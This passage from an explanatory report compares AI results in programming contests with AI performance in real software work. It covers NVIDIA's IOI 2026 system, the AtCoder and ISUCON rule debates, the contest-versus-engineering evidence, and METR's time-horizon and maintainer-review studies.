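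**Choosing.** The system then looks for ten programs that differ as much as possible. It measures the similarity of two programs, sim(c, z), by comparing the short runs of code they contain. The first choice is the program that ranks highest on a rough measure of quality, Q. Each later choice is

c_next = the program c outside C with the largest value of min over z in C of [1 − sim(c, z)]

where C is the set of programs chosen so far. The quantity 1 − sim is a distance. For every remaining program, the system finds the distance to the nearest program already chosen, and it picks the one for which that distance is greatest.

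Suppose the system has chosen programs P and Q1 and three others remain.

| Program | Distance from P | Distance from Q1 | Smaller distance |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| R | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| S | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| T | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

R is almost a copy of P, and S is close to Q1. T is fairly far from both, so the system chooses T.

After choosing ten programs, it groups every other program with the most similar of the ten. It then submits the program with the highest Q from each group.

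Q ranks programs by a list of features, using each one only to break ties on those before it. The features are, in order, whether the program compiles, a score for outward signs of completeness, the program's length divided by 800 and rounded down, and the number of attempts that produced exactly the same code. If two programs tie on the first two features and have lengths of 1,700 and 2,300, both lengths give 2, so the program that more attempts produced ranks higher. A program of length 2,500 that tied with them on the first two features would rank above both, because its length gives 3.

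None of these features tests whether a program gives the right answer. The completeness score gives credit for a main function, though the prompt tells the model to leave one out of IOI programs unless the task requires it. AlphaCode had grouped its programs by their outputs, which is a better way to tell whether two programs work differently. GenCorrect's first four rounds mostly rely on submitting a varied set of programs and using the judge's results to see which ones work.

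**Learning from the scores.** After each round, the system updates the best score so far on every subtask t:

A_r(t) = max(A_{r−1}(t), highest s_t(c) among the programs submitted in round r)

Here s_t(c) is the score of program c on subtask t, and A_0(t) is zero. The IOI calculates its totals the same way.

The counting problem described earlier, with 30 points for short rows and 70 for full-size ones, shows how this helps. If the best programs in the first round try every stretch, the record is 30 out of 30 and 0 out of 70. In the second round, the system gives the model this record and some of the earlier programs with their scores, including the strongest overall and ones that make progress where points are still missing. The prompt requires the model to choose an unfinished subtask, here the 70-point one, and allows it to discard the earlier programs. A single program that uses running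 totals then completes the task.

This feedback raised scores considerably in NVIDIA's tests on the 2025 tasks. An earlier version of the large model averaged 343.9 points after one round and 502.0 after five, passing the gold cut-off in the third, with the 50 submissions allowed per task. Without feedback, submitting 200 independent programs per task would have earned it about 505.

**The last round.** The gains in these tests shrank from round to round, so NVIDIA expected little from a fifth batch of 200. At the IOI, it had the model write 1,000 programs in the last round and chose ten of them more carefully:

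1. The model wrote 50 programs that generate test inputs, along with programs that check whether the inputs follow the task's rules.
2. The system ran them until it had 100 valid inputs.
3. It ran every program that compiled on all of these inputs.
4. The model wrote a scoring script based on the task's subtasks.
5. The script ranked the programs, and the system submitted the top ten.

Ficek and colleagues adapted this from the clustering method that some of them had used for their run on the 2025 IOI. The adapted version checks how programs behave, which the earlier rounds hadn't done. But the model also wrote the tests and the scoring script, so if it had misunderstood a task, it could have repeated the mistake in the programs, the tests and the script.

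The system could write 10,800 programs for the whole Olympiad, or 1,800 per task, and submit 300 in total. If these attempts were as long as those on the 2025 tasks, they came to about 900 million tokens. NVIDIA used up to 760 of its GB300 processors at once. Ficek and colleagues call the result a comparison of systems under the same time and submission limits, and don't claim that the resources were equal.

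### Luck and supervision

After the contest, NVIDIA ran the ordinary version of GenCorrect, without the enlarged last round, five more times on the same tasks. The runs scored between 495.0 and 545.8 points, with an average of 521.72. The lowest score was about three points below Xu's, and the average was 23 points above it.

These repeats are unusually useful because most AI contest results come from a single run. They suggest that NVIDIA's system was usually, but not always, better than the 2026 winner on these six tasks. They also give little reason to think the enlarged last round helped, because the live score was only 13.68 points above the average of the repeats, whose scores spanned about 50 points.

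Xu's score also came from a single attempt. According to Global Times' *China tops medal table at International Olympiad in Informatics* (2026), Xu said the first day had not gone well and a comeback on the second day had won the title. With two good days, Xu might have outscored some of NVIDIA's runs.

The tasks seem to have been harder for pupils than those of 2025, since the gold cut-off fell by 77 points. NVIDIA's average rose by about 20 points between the two sets, although it may have used slightly different models. A low human score on an Olympiad task therefore doesn't mean the task is hard for AI. Xu was also the best of a few hundred school pupils, so the result is weaker evidence of how AI compares with the best adults than the AtCoder finals are.

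The IOI did not supervise NVIDIA's run or include it in the ranking, and Ficek and colleagues describe the run as an unofficial benchmark. They report using the contestants' submission platform and thank the IOI for its support, so the IOI's judge probably produced the scores. No independent observer could confirm that the system stayed offline or that no engineer helped it during the ten hours.

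The same was true of OpenAI's sixth place in 2025. NVIDIA also sells the processors its system ran on, so it gains from a result that shows what a large number of them can do. But it plans to release the model and the code for running and testing it. Others could then repeat the experiment on the same tasks, although few will have 760 processors.

### Other entrants, and a postponed final

In February 2026, the IOI's president, Sun Teck Tan, told the governing committee that he planned an AI competition that year, run "in a more proper and formal way than in 2025", according to IOI's *Minutes of 9 February to 13 February Meetings* (2026). The secretary, J.P. Pretti, pointed out that the committee had not yet agreed to one. Interest was "cautious but open", and the committee formed a working group. One member, Fredrik Niemelä, wanted a clear plan by June.

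During the discussion, the treasurer, Eljakim Schrijvers, put the IOI's central sponsorship at roughly 300,000 euros and said that two sponsors had recently withdrawn. The committee kept him involved in the AI plans because of the sponsors and because AI entrants might have to pay extra costs.

It is unclear whether this competition took place. No official AI standings from Tashkent seem to have appeared, and neither OpenAI nor Google appears to have announced a result. The Decoder wrote in July that the IOI would probably be OpenAI's next target. The company may have stayed away, or entered and not disclosed a poor score. *Humanize Olympiad Agents* reports what seems to be the only other known AI result on the 2026 tasks, in which a system built on GPT-5.6 reached the gold cut-off.

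AI also has no result at the 2026 ICPC World Finals, which the ICPC has postponed to April 2027. The draft programme in ICPC's *Schedule of Events* (2026), last updated on 23 July, still had the teams competing on 19 November.

### Separate divisions

After the finals, AtCoder still had to decide how to handle AI in its ordinary contests. Its rules for heuristic contests banned agents that automatically run a program and revise it based on the results, over and over. Sakana AI's agent had won this way, with special permission. AtCoder's *Planned Changes to the Generative AI Rules for AHC* (2026) explains that some chat services now run such a loop by themselves after an ordinary request. This made the rule hard to follow, since somebody who asked for help with a program could break it without knowing.

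AtCoder therefore planned to ban generative AI from its short heuristic contests, except for code completion tools such as GitHub Copilot. In its long contests, it planned to allow ordinary chat services, including those that test code, because users can't easily tell how the services work internally. Scripts that generate many programs and select the best by score would stay banned.

On 30 July, AtCoder withdrew the part about chat services. It is now considering two divisions for its long contests, one for humans only and one that allows AI, and has surveyed its users. It has promised that the final rules will state clearly whether people may use chat services that automatically test and improve code.

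Two divisions would let people compete for a title without having to beat an AI, and the AI division could provide regular live results of the kind that Codeforces doesn't allow. Keeping AI out of the human division would be harder, because entrants in AtCoder's regular contests work from home. The rule would depend largely on their honesty, and a long contest gives them plenty of time to ask an AI for help.

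Of the 57 tasks proposed for the 2026 IOI by February, nine were poor-quality AI output, according to the IOI minutes. The scientific committee was still short of good easy problems.

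## How contest problems differ from software engineering

Programmers at work rarely get a problem that someone else has already defined completely, as contestants do. How well a contest win predicts software engineering ability depends on which skills the two share, and on whether people with contest skills tend to have the other skills engineering requires.

### Two tasks compared

The counting problem described earlier is typical of contests. Its statement gives the size of the row, allows negative numbers and sets a two-second time limit. *AlphaCode as a dog speaking mediocre English*, a post on Scott Aaronson's blog, notes that contests always supply a complete specification in English and example inputs and outputs.

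Suppose an online shop has run for ten years on an 800,000-line program, and a manager asks for a way to cancel part of an order. A customer bought three shirts at €20 each, got €10 off for spending at least €50, and paid €50. The customer now cancels one shirt. The refund could be €20, the price of a shirt, or €16.67, a third of what the customer paid. It could also be €10, since the two remaining shirts cost €40 and no longer earn the discount. All three amounts are defensible, and nobody can write a test for the correct refund until someone decides which it is. The programmer has to notice the question and find out who can answer it.

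A solution to the counting problem might be 20 lines in an empty file. The shop's change might need only 40 lines, but the programmer first has to find every part of the program that assumes an order is either cancelled or not. These parts may include the warehouse screen, the invoices and the monthly tax report, and if the programmer misses one, it might be weeks before anyone notices.

In a contest, the judge's hidden tests decide whether a program is correct. Programmers working on a shop's refund code write their own tests, and anyone who has misunderstood the refund rule will write tests that confirm the misunderstanding. This is one reason a colleague usually reads a change before it goes live. The colleague may reject code that gets every refund right, for example because it copies a calculation from another file. If the tax rules changed, somebody would have to correct both copies,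 and might know about only one.

Contest code can be messy because nobody needs it after the judge accepts it, whereas a company's code may run for another ten years and be maintained by people who never met its author. I_love_Hoang_Yen, a Codeforces user, acknowledged that most competitors have gone back to their old contest code and had no idea what they had done, but argued that people who have had this experience would not naturally write such code when they had to maintain it.

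Contest programming and software engineering share some skills. If the shop wanted its total sales for thousands of different date ranges, running totals would make the report fast, though most changes don't need such techniques. Both jobs involve debugging, whether the error is a count of 3 instead of 5 or a refund that is a cent too low. Both also require careful reading. A contestant who overlooks the negative numbers may choose a method that works only for positive ones.

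Contests test whether somebody can find an unfamiliar algorithm within minutes, which few jobs require. They don't test whether the person can work out what a customer needs, learn their way around a huge program or persuade a colleague, so a contest result is direct evidence of only some of the skills a software engineer needs.

### Norvig's remark

The best-known evidence on how human contest winners perform at work comes from Peter Norvig, a director of research at Google. He said in a talk that winning contests "was actually a negative factor for performing well on the job", as quoted in *Berksons paradox* (2015). He suggested that winners were used to hacking together a solution quickly and moving on, which may not suit a job. People still cite the remark, usually without the data behind it.

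In *No, programming competitions don't produce bad engineers* (2017), Bartholomew Furrow, who once led engineering for Google's Code Jam contest, described a model that a Google team trained in the mid-2000s to predict which employees would perform well. The model gave each feature of an employee a positive or negative score, and taking part in programming contests got a negative one.

Norvig had spoken of winners, but according to Furrow the model had no feature for how well someone did in a contest. Someone who won the TopCoder Open, a major international contest, got the same label as someone who lost a weak regional round. A negative score could therefore have come entirely from people with poor results.

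The score of a single feature is also hard to interpret when features overlap. In Furrow's example, a model that predicted clicks on advertisements lowered the chance of a click by 10 per cent if the user and the advertiser were both in Germany. Another feature, for users in Germany who saw a German word in the advertisement, might have raised the chance by 20 per cent. Most of the first group would also belong to the second, so being in Germany could still raise the chance overall. Contest participation could have got its negative score in the same way, if it overlapped with a feature that had a large positive score.

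Furrow had an interest in defending contests, and he admits that part of his story is hearsay, including his claim that Google shut the project down after senior engineers attacked it. But Norvig himself later withdrew the finding. He explained that the correlation had held in a small early data set and vanished when Google gathered more data. He concluded that anyone who tracks many rare events will find some false correlations and can always make up a story to explain them. If a model includes 100 features that have no effect, and each has a 5 per cent chance of looking important by accident, about five will look important.

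### How hiring can reverse a correlation

Even if the negative correlation had been real, it would not have meant that contest skill makes people worse at their jobs. Google's data covered only people it had hired, and hiring can make two good qualities look negatively correlated among employees.

Suppose 1,000 people apply to a company, and their performance in the job would depend only on strengths that contests don't test.

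| Applicants | With the other strengths | Without them | Share with them |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Good at contests | 80 | 120 | 40% |
| Not good at contests | 120 | 680 | 15% |

Among the applicants, contest skill is a good sign, because people who have it are more than twice as likely to have the other strengths. Now the company hires the 320 people with at least one of the two qualities and rejects the 680 with neither. Of the 200 employees who are good at contests, still only 80, or 40 per cent, have the other strengths. But all 120 of the remaining employees have those strengths, since the company had no other reason to hire them. In a study of the staff, contest skill would therefore be associated with much worse performance.

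The same thing happens if the two qualities are unrelated. If 40 applicants have both qualities, 160 have only the first, 160 have only the second and 640 have neither, then 20 per cent of applicants with the first quality have the second, and so do 20 per cent of those without the first. Among those hired, the figures are 20 per cent for people with the first quality and 100 per cent for people without it.

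This effect is called Berkson's paradox. *Berksons paradox* illustrates it with a university that scores applicants from 0 to 100 on contests and again on job performance, and admits those whose scores add up to at least 150. An applicant with 100 for contests needs 50 for job performance, while one with 60 needs 90. If applicants' job scores are evenly spread and unrelated to their contest scores, admitted students with 100 for contests will average 75 on job performance, and those with 60 will average 95.

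Selection doesn't always reverse a correlation, however. *Norvig's claim that programming competitions correlate negatively with being good on the job* (2015) describes a simulation in which contest skill and job performance were slightly positively correlated among all applicants. When the company hired perfectly, the correlation among its employees was still positive, at almost 0.2. It turned negative when interviewers gave contests too much weight, and became positive again when they reduced that weight. Such a company should give contests less weight but needn't ignore them.

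Google may well have overrated contest results. Furrow got an internship there after a single phone interview, with a physics degree, no experience and a good Code Jam result. Norvig had noticed a similar oddity in other hiring data. In a passage from the book *Coders at Work* that *Interviewing* (2010) reproduces, he says that getting the worst possible score from one interviewer was among the best predictors of success at Google. This is probably because people hired despite such a score had done something else extremely well.

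Norvig's correction leaves open whether contest success predicts job performance. Even if the two are unrelated among Google's employees, they could still be positively related among applicants, because selection tends to lower the correlation among those hired. To find out, a company would have to hire some people without regard to their contest results and track them all for years. Few companies would want to do this, and good evidence linking contest results to later careers seems scarce.

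### Practising with AI

A newer problem is that a programmer's record may partly reflect an AI's work. Yao's study of Codeforces users, first released in June 2026, examines whether practice that looks AI-assisted is associated with real skill. It covers 2018 to 2025 and links some users to ICPC and IOI rosters. At those contests, supervisors enforce a ban on AI.

Yao could not see who used AI, so he looked for signs of it. Someone who submits an AI's program will solve more problems on the first try, need fewer attempts per problem and make fewer quick corrections. Yao combined these three into one measure. Practice shifted in that direction among people who joined around the time GitHub Copilot and ChatGPT appeared, but the shift did not closely match the timing of either release. Some of it could have other causes, such as people testing more carefully before submitting.

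Among users with no link to the ICPC or the IOI, those who were one standard deviation higher on this measure gained about 18 fewer rating points after ChatGPT's release, a small effect equal to about 6 per cent of the average gain. The effect was even smaller among users on the two contests' rosters and could have been due to chance.

At the ICPC itself, the pattern was the opposite. Among contestants who started on Codeforces in the AI era, those whose practice had shifted more towards the AI-like style were on higher-scoring teams. The evidence is borderline, since a result at least that strong would appear by chance about 5.5 per cent of the time if there were no real association.

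Yao's explanation is itself a selection effect. Some people let AI do their practice and learn little, while others use it for hints and explanations and learn more. The two groups have similar practice records, but mostly the second group gets through qualifying rounds held without AI. Yao cites an experiment that fits this explanation. Developers had to learn a new programming library, and those with access to AI did worse on average in a quiz afterwards. Within the AI group, people who had asked for explanations still learned the library, but people who had left the coding or debugging to the AI scored far lower. Participants chose how to use the AI, so better learners may have been more likely to ask for explanations.

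If this is right, supervised contests have become more useful as a test of what a person can do alone. But employers increasingly want to know what a person can do with AI, which none of these results measure.

### ISUCON 2026

ISUCON, a Japanese contest that began in 2011, sets a task much closer to real software work than typical contest problems. Teams of one to three people get a working but slow web service and compete to make it faster. In 2026 they have eight hours (ISUCON, 2026). An automatic benchmark simulates thousands of users and awards points for each successful action. *ISUCON2026 問題解説と講評* (whywaita, 2026), the official review by one of the problem setters, reports that 856 teams registered and 662 completed a benchmark run.

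The service was a photo-sharing network with users in Asia, Europe and America. Every region shared one database in Asia, and each message between regions took an extra 100 milliseconds. A page in Europe that made ten database requests one after another would take at least a second. Delays also reduced the number of new users, because a simulated user who got through within a quarter of a second invited two friends, while one who waited two seconds or more invited nobody.

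ISUCON's organisers put no limits on AI. They could not have enforced a complete ban, and they believed that the fastest team should win by whatever means. But many people had reported that AI agents could quickly beat the winning scores of past ISUCONs, and whywaita worried that the event would become a contest over who spent the most on agents.

The problem setters therefore hid much of the problem outside the source code. Teams had to read the logs to recognise abusive users, and could see the huge stock of old photos only on the servers. The setters also left out a flaw found in nearly every earlier ISUCON, in which a program fetches a list from the database and then makes a separate request for each item. Agents now fix that flaw almost instantly. whywaita wanted teams to have to judge which of many possible improvements to make.

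Most accounts of ISUCON 2026 describe people who hardly touched the code. In *ISUCON2026に参加して学生2位でした*, pirosiki (2026) describes a team that had planned for the AI to read and write all the code. The team had prepared tools for the wrong database system, and the AI adapted them on the spot. They came second among students and 36th overall, with 211,213 points. On another team, three people ran separate agents and borrowed one another's best ideas. ikura-hamu (2026), in *ISUCON 2026 リアクティブ二子玉川～♪ ブログ #ISUCON*, explains that an agent left alone tends to keep making small improvements and miss a much larger one. The agents shared the servers, so they reserved turns by messaging each other on Discord. That team scored about 127,000 points.

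The runner-up at ISUCON2026 scored 475,546. Claude Code and later OpenAI's Codex did the work, and *ISUCON2026 準優勝 参加記* (ichyo, 2026) gives a timeline of it.

| Time | Score | Main changes since the previous row |
|---|---:|---|
| 10:16 | 3,628 | None (the original program) |
| 12:28 | 92,537 | Rewritten in Rust, with the data in memory in every region |
| 13:23 | 273,384 | Second Asian server in use, faster image signatures |
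| 15:11 | 323,454 | Faster photo checks, invalid uploads refused at once |
| 16:18 | 394,038 | Logins handled in each user's own region |
| 16:39 | 466,166 | Login records saved to disk in batches |
| 17:54 | 475,546 | Measuring code removed |

Much of the gap between these teams came from their designs. Once every region held its own copy of the data, users no longer had to wait for the database in Asia. whywaita had expected the best solutions to work this way. pirosiki's team had practised keeping everything in memory, but on the day it mostly read from the database, because some data had to stay consistent between regions. ichyo's program kept data consistent by copying each change to the other regions before confirming it.

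ichyo thought that the most useful step came later, when the score had been stuck near 300,000 for two hours. The team discarded its theories and had the agents start again from the logs and measurements. It turned out that many points came from users who logged in, looked at old photos, logged out and immediately began again. Each login spent 120 to 170 milliseconds waiting, almost entirely for copies to reach other regions. Codex proposed handling logins locally, which cut the average from about 141 milliseconds to 45.

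This kind of judgement was meant to come from people, but here an AI supplied the idea after being told to re-examine the evidence. laiso (2026), in *ISUCON2026をClaude Codeが優勝したらしい*, reports that the winner, kawasy, a former chief technology officer of Wantedly, went further, using a harness around Claude Code that ran on its own for the full eight hours. It also abandoned the database and kept the data in memory on every server. kawasy had spent more than three months building the harness and testing it on old and home-made problems, and laiso considers this preparation more important than the autonomous run.

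Chance affected the order near the top. Only a team's last benchmark run counted, and late in the day ichyo's scores with the same code ranged from about 410,000 to 500,000. If ichyo had stopped one run earlier, it would have come fourth.

ISUCON tests skills that algorithm contests leave out, such as understanding an existing system and finding out what is slow. Some teams also had to ask about unclear rules, and whywaita suspected that agents had written some of those questions, including three from one team within about eight minutes. But the benchmark still reduced success to one number, and laiso was unsure whether the winning approach would work for applications whose goals are harder to define. Teams also didn't have to maintain their code afterwards, and ichyo told the agent to put the score ahead of maintainability because the contest would last only a day.

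## What AI's contest results have predicted about its software work

In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 set AI records on Codeforces and on a test of fixing real software. AI scores on both have risen a lot since then, but people have found AI's software work much harder to rely on than its contest programs.

### Software tests in OpenAI's contest paper

*Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models*, OpenAI's paper of February 2025, includes two tests of software work. HackerRank Astra has 65 small projects, such as adding a feature to a website built with a common framework. SWE-bench Verified has 500 real issues from open-source projects. A model gets the project's code and a description of the issue, and must write a change that passes hidden tests. OpenAI had people check these 500 tasks because the larger collection they came from included vague descriptions and tests that correct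 solutions could fail.

Astra has no public tests that OpenAI could use to reject bad programs, as it did in contests, and OpenAI used no special selection procedure on SWE-bench Verified. The scores on both benchmarks therefore depend mostly on the models. The table compares the gains from one model to the next, with the software gains in percentage points.

| Step | Codeforces rating | Astra, first attempt | SWE-bench Verified |
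|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o to o1-preview | +450 | +10.0 | +8.1 |
| o1-preview to o1 | +415 | +3.0 | +8.6 |
| o1 to o3 | +1,051 | not published | +22.8 |

With each new model, scores on SWE-bench Verified rose about two points for every 100 points gained in contest rating. Gains on Astra were less regular. The step from o1-preview to o1 raised the contest rating almost as much as the previous step did, but raised the Astra score less than a third as much. o1 completed 63.9 per cent of Astra's projects at the first attempt.

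These figures fit OpenAI's conclusion that better reasoning helps with software as well as contests. They don't show that training for contests improved the models' software work, because each model differed from the last in several ways. For example, OpenAI had not trained o1-preview to run code or edit files, so some of the later gains on SWE-bench Verified may have come from better use of tools.

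OpenAI made o1-ioi by giving o1 extra training on programming problems, which raised its Codeforces rating. Comparing the two models on SWE-bench Verified could have shown whether that training also improved software work, because the training would have been the obvious cause of any gain, but OpenAI published no software score for o1-ioi.

The close match between the two measures didn't last. o3 solved 71.7 per cent of SWE-bench Verified in December 2024, and the best score in August 2025 was still only about 75 per cent, according to a comment under tdo (2025), *tdko's Shortform*. The next month, OpenAI's system solved every problem at the ICPC finals. SWE-bench Verified scores rose slowly partly because the benchmark was running out of fair tasks. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026 because many of the remaining tasks had faulty tests and models had seen some of the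 solutions in training.

### Developers with and without AI

In the first half of 2025, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, ran a randomised trial, described in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025). Sixteen experienced developers listed 246 tasks from large open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one.

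The tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI. The developers had expected AI to save them 24 per cent of their time, and after the trial they still thought it had saved them 20 per cent.

The result was surprising because OpenAI estimated at the time that o3 could beat 99.8 per cent of Codeforces competitors. But the developers mostly used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, not o3, and the trial measured how fast people worked with AI rather than what AI could do alone. The developers also knew their projects so well that explaining a task to the AI and correcting its work could easily take longer than doing the task themselves.

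METR's later results weakly suggest that AI speeds developers up instead. In February 2026, METR estimated that developers from the first trial now took 18 per cent less time with AI, and that newly recruited developers took 4 per cent less. The plausible range for the first group ran from 38 per cent less time to 9 per cent more, and for the second from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more.

The true saving was probably larger, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and others held back tasks they didn't want to risk doing by hand, presumably the ones where AI helped most. METR therefore decided to change the experiment. Its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) mentions automated analysis of coding agents' transcripts as another source of evidence.

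### Code that passes its tests

METR's *Research Update: Algorithmic vs. Holistic Evaluation* (2025) also examined whether project maintainers could use code that an AI had written alone. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two of the projects in the developer trial. Its code passed the maintainers' tests on 38 per cent of the tasks, but METR judged that none of it could be accepted into the projects as it stood. Typical faults were missing tests, poor documentation and messy code. METR estimated that even the code that passed needed another 20 to 30 minutes of a person's work.

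A larger METR study from March 2026, *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*, had four maintainers review 296 changes to their projects written by AI models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. The maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the SWE-bench tests. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) attributes the rejections to poor code quality and failure to follow the projects' conventions.

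Maintainers are a strict and inconsistent standard. They rejected about a third of the human-written changes that their projects had already accepted, so METR adjusted the AI results accordingly. The agents also couldn't respond to a reviewer's comments, as a human contributor normally would, and many of the rejected changes might have needed only one more round of revision. Still, a contest judge would have accepted every change that passed the tests. For these models, a benchmark score overstated how much work was immediately usable by about a factor of two.

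### The length of task that AI can complete

SWE-bench Verified was nearly exhausted within two years, but METR has another measure that can go on rising. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) define a model's 50 per cent time horizon as the length of task that it completes half the time. Length here means how long a skilled person needs, not how long the model takes. METR fits a curve to each model's successes and failures, which can be written as

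P = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

Here P is the chance that the model completes a task that takes a person time t, h is the model's horizon, and b determines how quickly P falls as tasks get longer. The formula has the same form as the Elo formula, with the task in place of the opponent.

According to tdo, in August 2025 GPT-5 had a 50 per cent horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80 per cent horizon of 25 minutes. These horizons give a b of about 0.8. On that curve, GPT-5 would complete about 23 per cent of ten-hour tasks and 95 per cent of four-minute ones.

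Horizons have grown quickly since. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 4 hours 49 minutes in late 2025, according to the forum post *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50% time horizon of around 4 hrs 49*. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the longest horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. Claude Opus 4.6 came out weeks later with a horizon of about 12 hours, and she called her forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026).

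METR's latest measurements appeared on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons now double every 3.6 months. If a working week is 40 hours, the horizon has grown more than 17-fold since GPT-5.

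The exact lengths are uncertain. METR's 95 per cent interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the set of tasks introduced in January, had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them and estimated how long the rest would take. According to a comment in the forum discussion, Opus 4.5 did better on tasks of four to 16 hours than on tasks of two to four hours, a result that is hard to explain except by the small number of tasks.

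ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent under every variation. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if METR's human testers were unusually fast or slow, so a 40-hour horizon could be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours. An error of that size would hardly affect the trend.

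### Shorter horizons in real work

The horizons inside AI companies are much shorter. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates the share of research tasks that the company's own coding agents finish without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that this share rose from 23 per cent in March to 46 per cent in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent for tasks of four to eight hours.

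These agents therefore had a 50 per cent horizon of no more than a few hours, whereas the estimate from METR's tasks was about a week. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) estimates that, at 80 per cent success, METR-style horizons are 33 times as long as those OpenAI's models achieve in OpenAI's own work, and 41 times as long as the equivalent at Google. He thinks benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks because a computer has to mark them, and that real work is messier.

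Some of this gap may have nothing to do with AI's ability, as Naam's critics have pointed out. Real work includes tasks that nobody could finish as described, perhaps because a file is missing or the idea is bad. Such tasks can greatly shorten an 80 per cent horizon. If 15 per cent of tasks at every length were impossible, a model would have to complete 94 per cent of the others to reach 80 per cent overall. On the curve for GPT-5, that would cut the 80 per cent horizon from 25 minutes to less than five. At that rate, impossible tasks alone could explain a fivefold gap, but not a 33-fold one.

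OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25 per cent of those that involved writing inference and serving code, which runs a finished model for its users. Researchers evidently find the agents useful anyway, as some use up to $23,000 of computing a day on them (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*).

### Large programs and faster programs

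Benchmarks from November 2026 set agents much bigger tasks than SWE-bench Verified did. *Multi-step SWE* (2026) has 69 tasks in which an agent must keep building on its own code. About half start from an existing open-source program and the rest from an empty or skeleton workspace. One task in the second group first requires the agent to write a working interpreter for the programming language PHP. The reference solution for that step has about 37,000 lines. Later steps require smaller changes, but agents still spent a median of 45 minutes on each.

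| Tasks solved (%) | All | Optimisation | New features | Version upgrades | Migration |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 18.5 | 34.7 | 12.5 | 8.8 | 19.2 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 10.1 | 12.5 | 6.9 | 5.0 | 19.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 6.9 | 5.6 | 5.6 | 2.5 | 17.3 |

These scores are low for models released after OpenAI's win at AtCoder in July, when a model comparable to GPT-5.6 beat every finalist. OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Astra solved about one in 14 of these tasks. An experienced programmer might need weeks for some of them, so a low score doesn't mean that AI is worse than people. Occasional mistakes also make long tasks harder to complete. An agent with a 75 per cent chance of getting each of six steps right would complete all six only about 18 per cent of the time.

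Agents do far better when asked to make a working program faster. *Accelerate Bench* (2026) compares 16 agents on 32 such tasks, with one run per agent on each task. Claude Sonnet 5.5 kept all 32 programs correct and made 23 of them at least twice as fast. Claude Opus 5.5 at least doubled the speed of 22, although Anthropic's safety filters stopped three of its runs. The other 14 agents also wrote mostly correct programs, but each at least doubled the speed on only 8 to 17 tasks.

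Claude Opus 5.5 beat the expert solution on 86 of 100 scientific coding tasks, according to EconoTimes' *Claude Opus 5.5 Outperformed Expert Solutions* (2026). Each agent in the test received a working program and some development data, and had up to 12 hours to improve or replace the program. Its final program was then scored on hidden test cases, and the agent won if that score was higher than the expert program's. The article doesn't name the study or the people behind it, so the quality of the expert solutions is hard to judge.

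GPT-6.1 Sol beat the experts on 81 tasks, GLM-5.3 on 67 and Grok 4.7 on 61. With one run per task, Opus 5.5's lead over GPT-6.1 Sol (86 to 81) could easily be luck, but its lead over Grok 4.7 (86 to 61) could not easily be. Few of Opus 5.5's wins were narrow, since it won 72 of the 86 by more than five points.

This format is very close to a heuristic contest, so OpenAI's win in the AtCoder heuristic final in July gave good reason to expect a strong result. However, AtCoder's finalists competed against the AI under the same time limit, whereas here each agent had to beat one existing program.

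### Freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) tests AI agents on 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay. It counts how often human reviewers consider the agent's work at least as good as the professional's. The median project had taken the freelancer 11.5 hours. Many of the projects involve design, video, architecture or games rather than ordinary software, so the index measures a much broader ability than programming.

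In October 2025, a month after OpenAI solved all twelve ICPC problems, the best agent succeeded on 2.5 per cent of the projects. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2 at a high effort setting, and about 21 per cent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. The best score had risen more than 16-fold in 13 months, but Fable 5.2 still fell short of the professional on most projects.

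### The two records side by side

The table sets the main contest results beside the software results from the same months.

| Period | Contests | Software and related work |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | o3 gets an estimated Codeforces rating of 2727 | o3 solves 71.7% of SWE-bench Verified |
| July to September 2025 | OpenAI comes second in AtCoder's heuristic final and sixth at the IOI, then solves 12 of 12 ICPC problems | GPT-5's horizon is 2 hours 17 minutes; METR reports that early-2025 AI slowed developers by 19% |
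| October to December 2025 | ALE-Agent wins an open heuristic contest | The best agent completes 2.5% of freelance projects; Opus 4.5's horizon is 4 hours 49 minutes |
| February to March 2026 | Gemini 3 Deep Think gets an estimated rating of 3455; GrandCode's team reports three first places | Opus 4.6's horizon is about 12 hours; maintainers reject half of the passing changes from older models |
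| July to October 2026 | OpenAI beats every AtCoder finalist; NVIDIA outscores the IOI winner | OpenAI's agents finish 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks alone |
| November to December 2026 | No major final | The longest horizons reach about a week; Fable 5.2 completes 41.3% of freelance projects; Opus 5.5 solves 18.5% of *Multi-step SWE* and beats experts on 86 of 100 scientific tasks |

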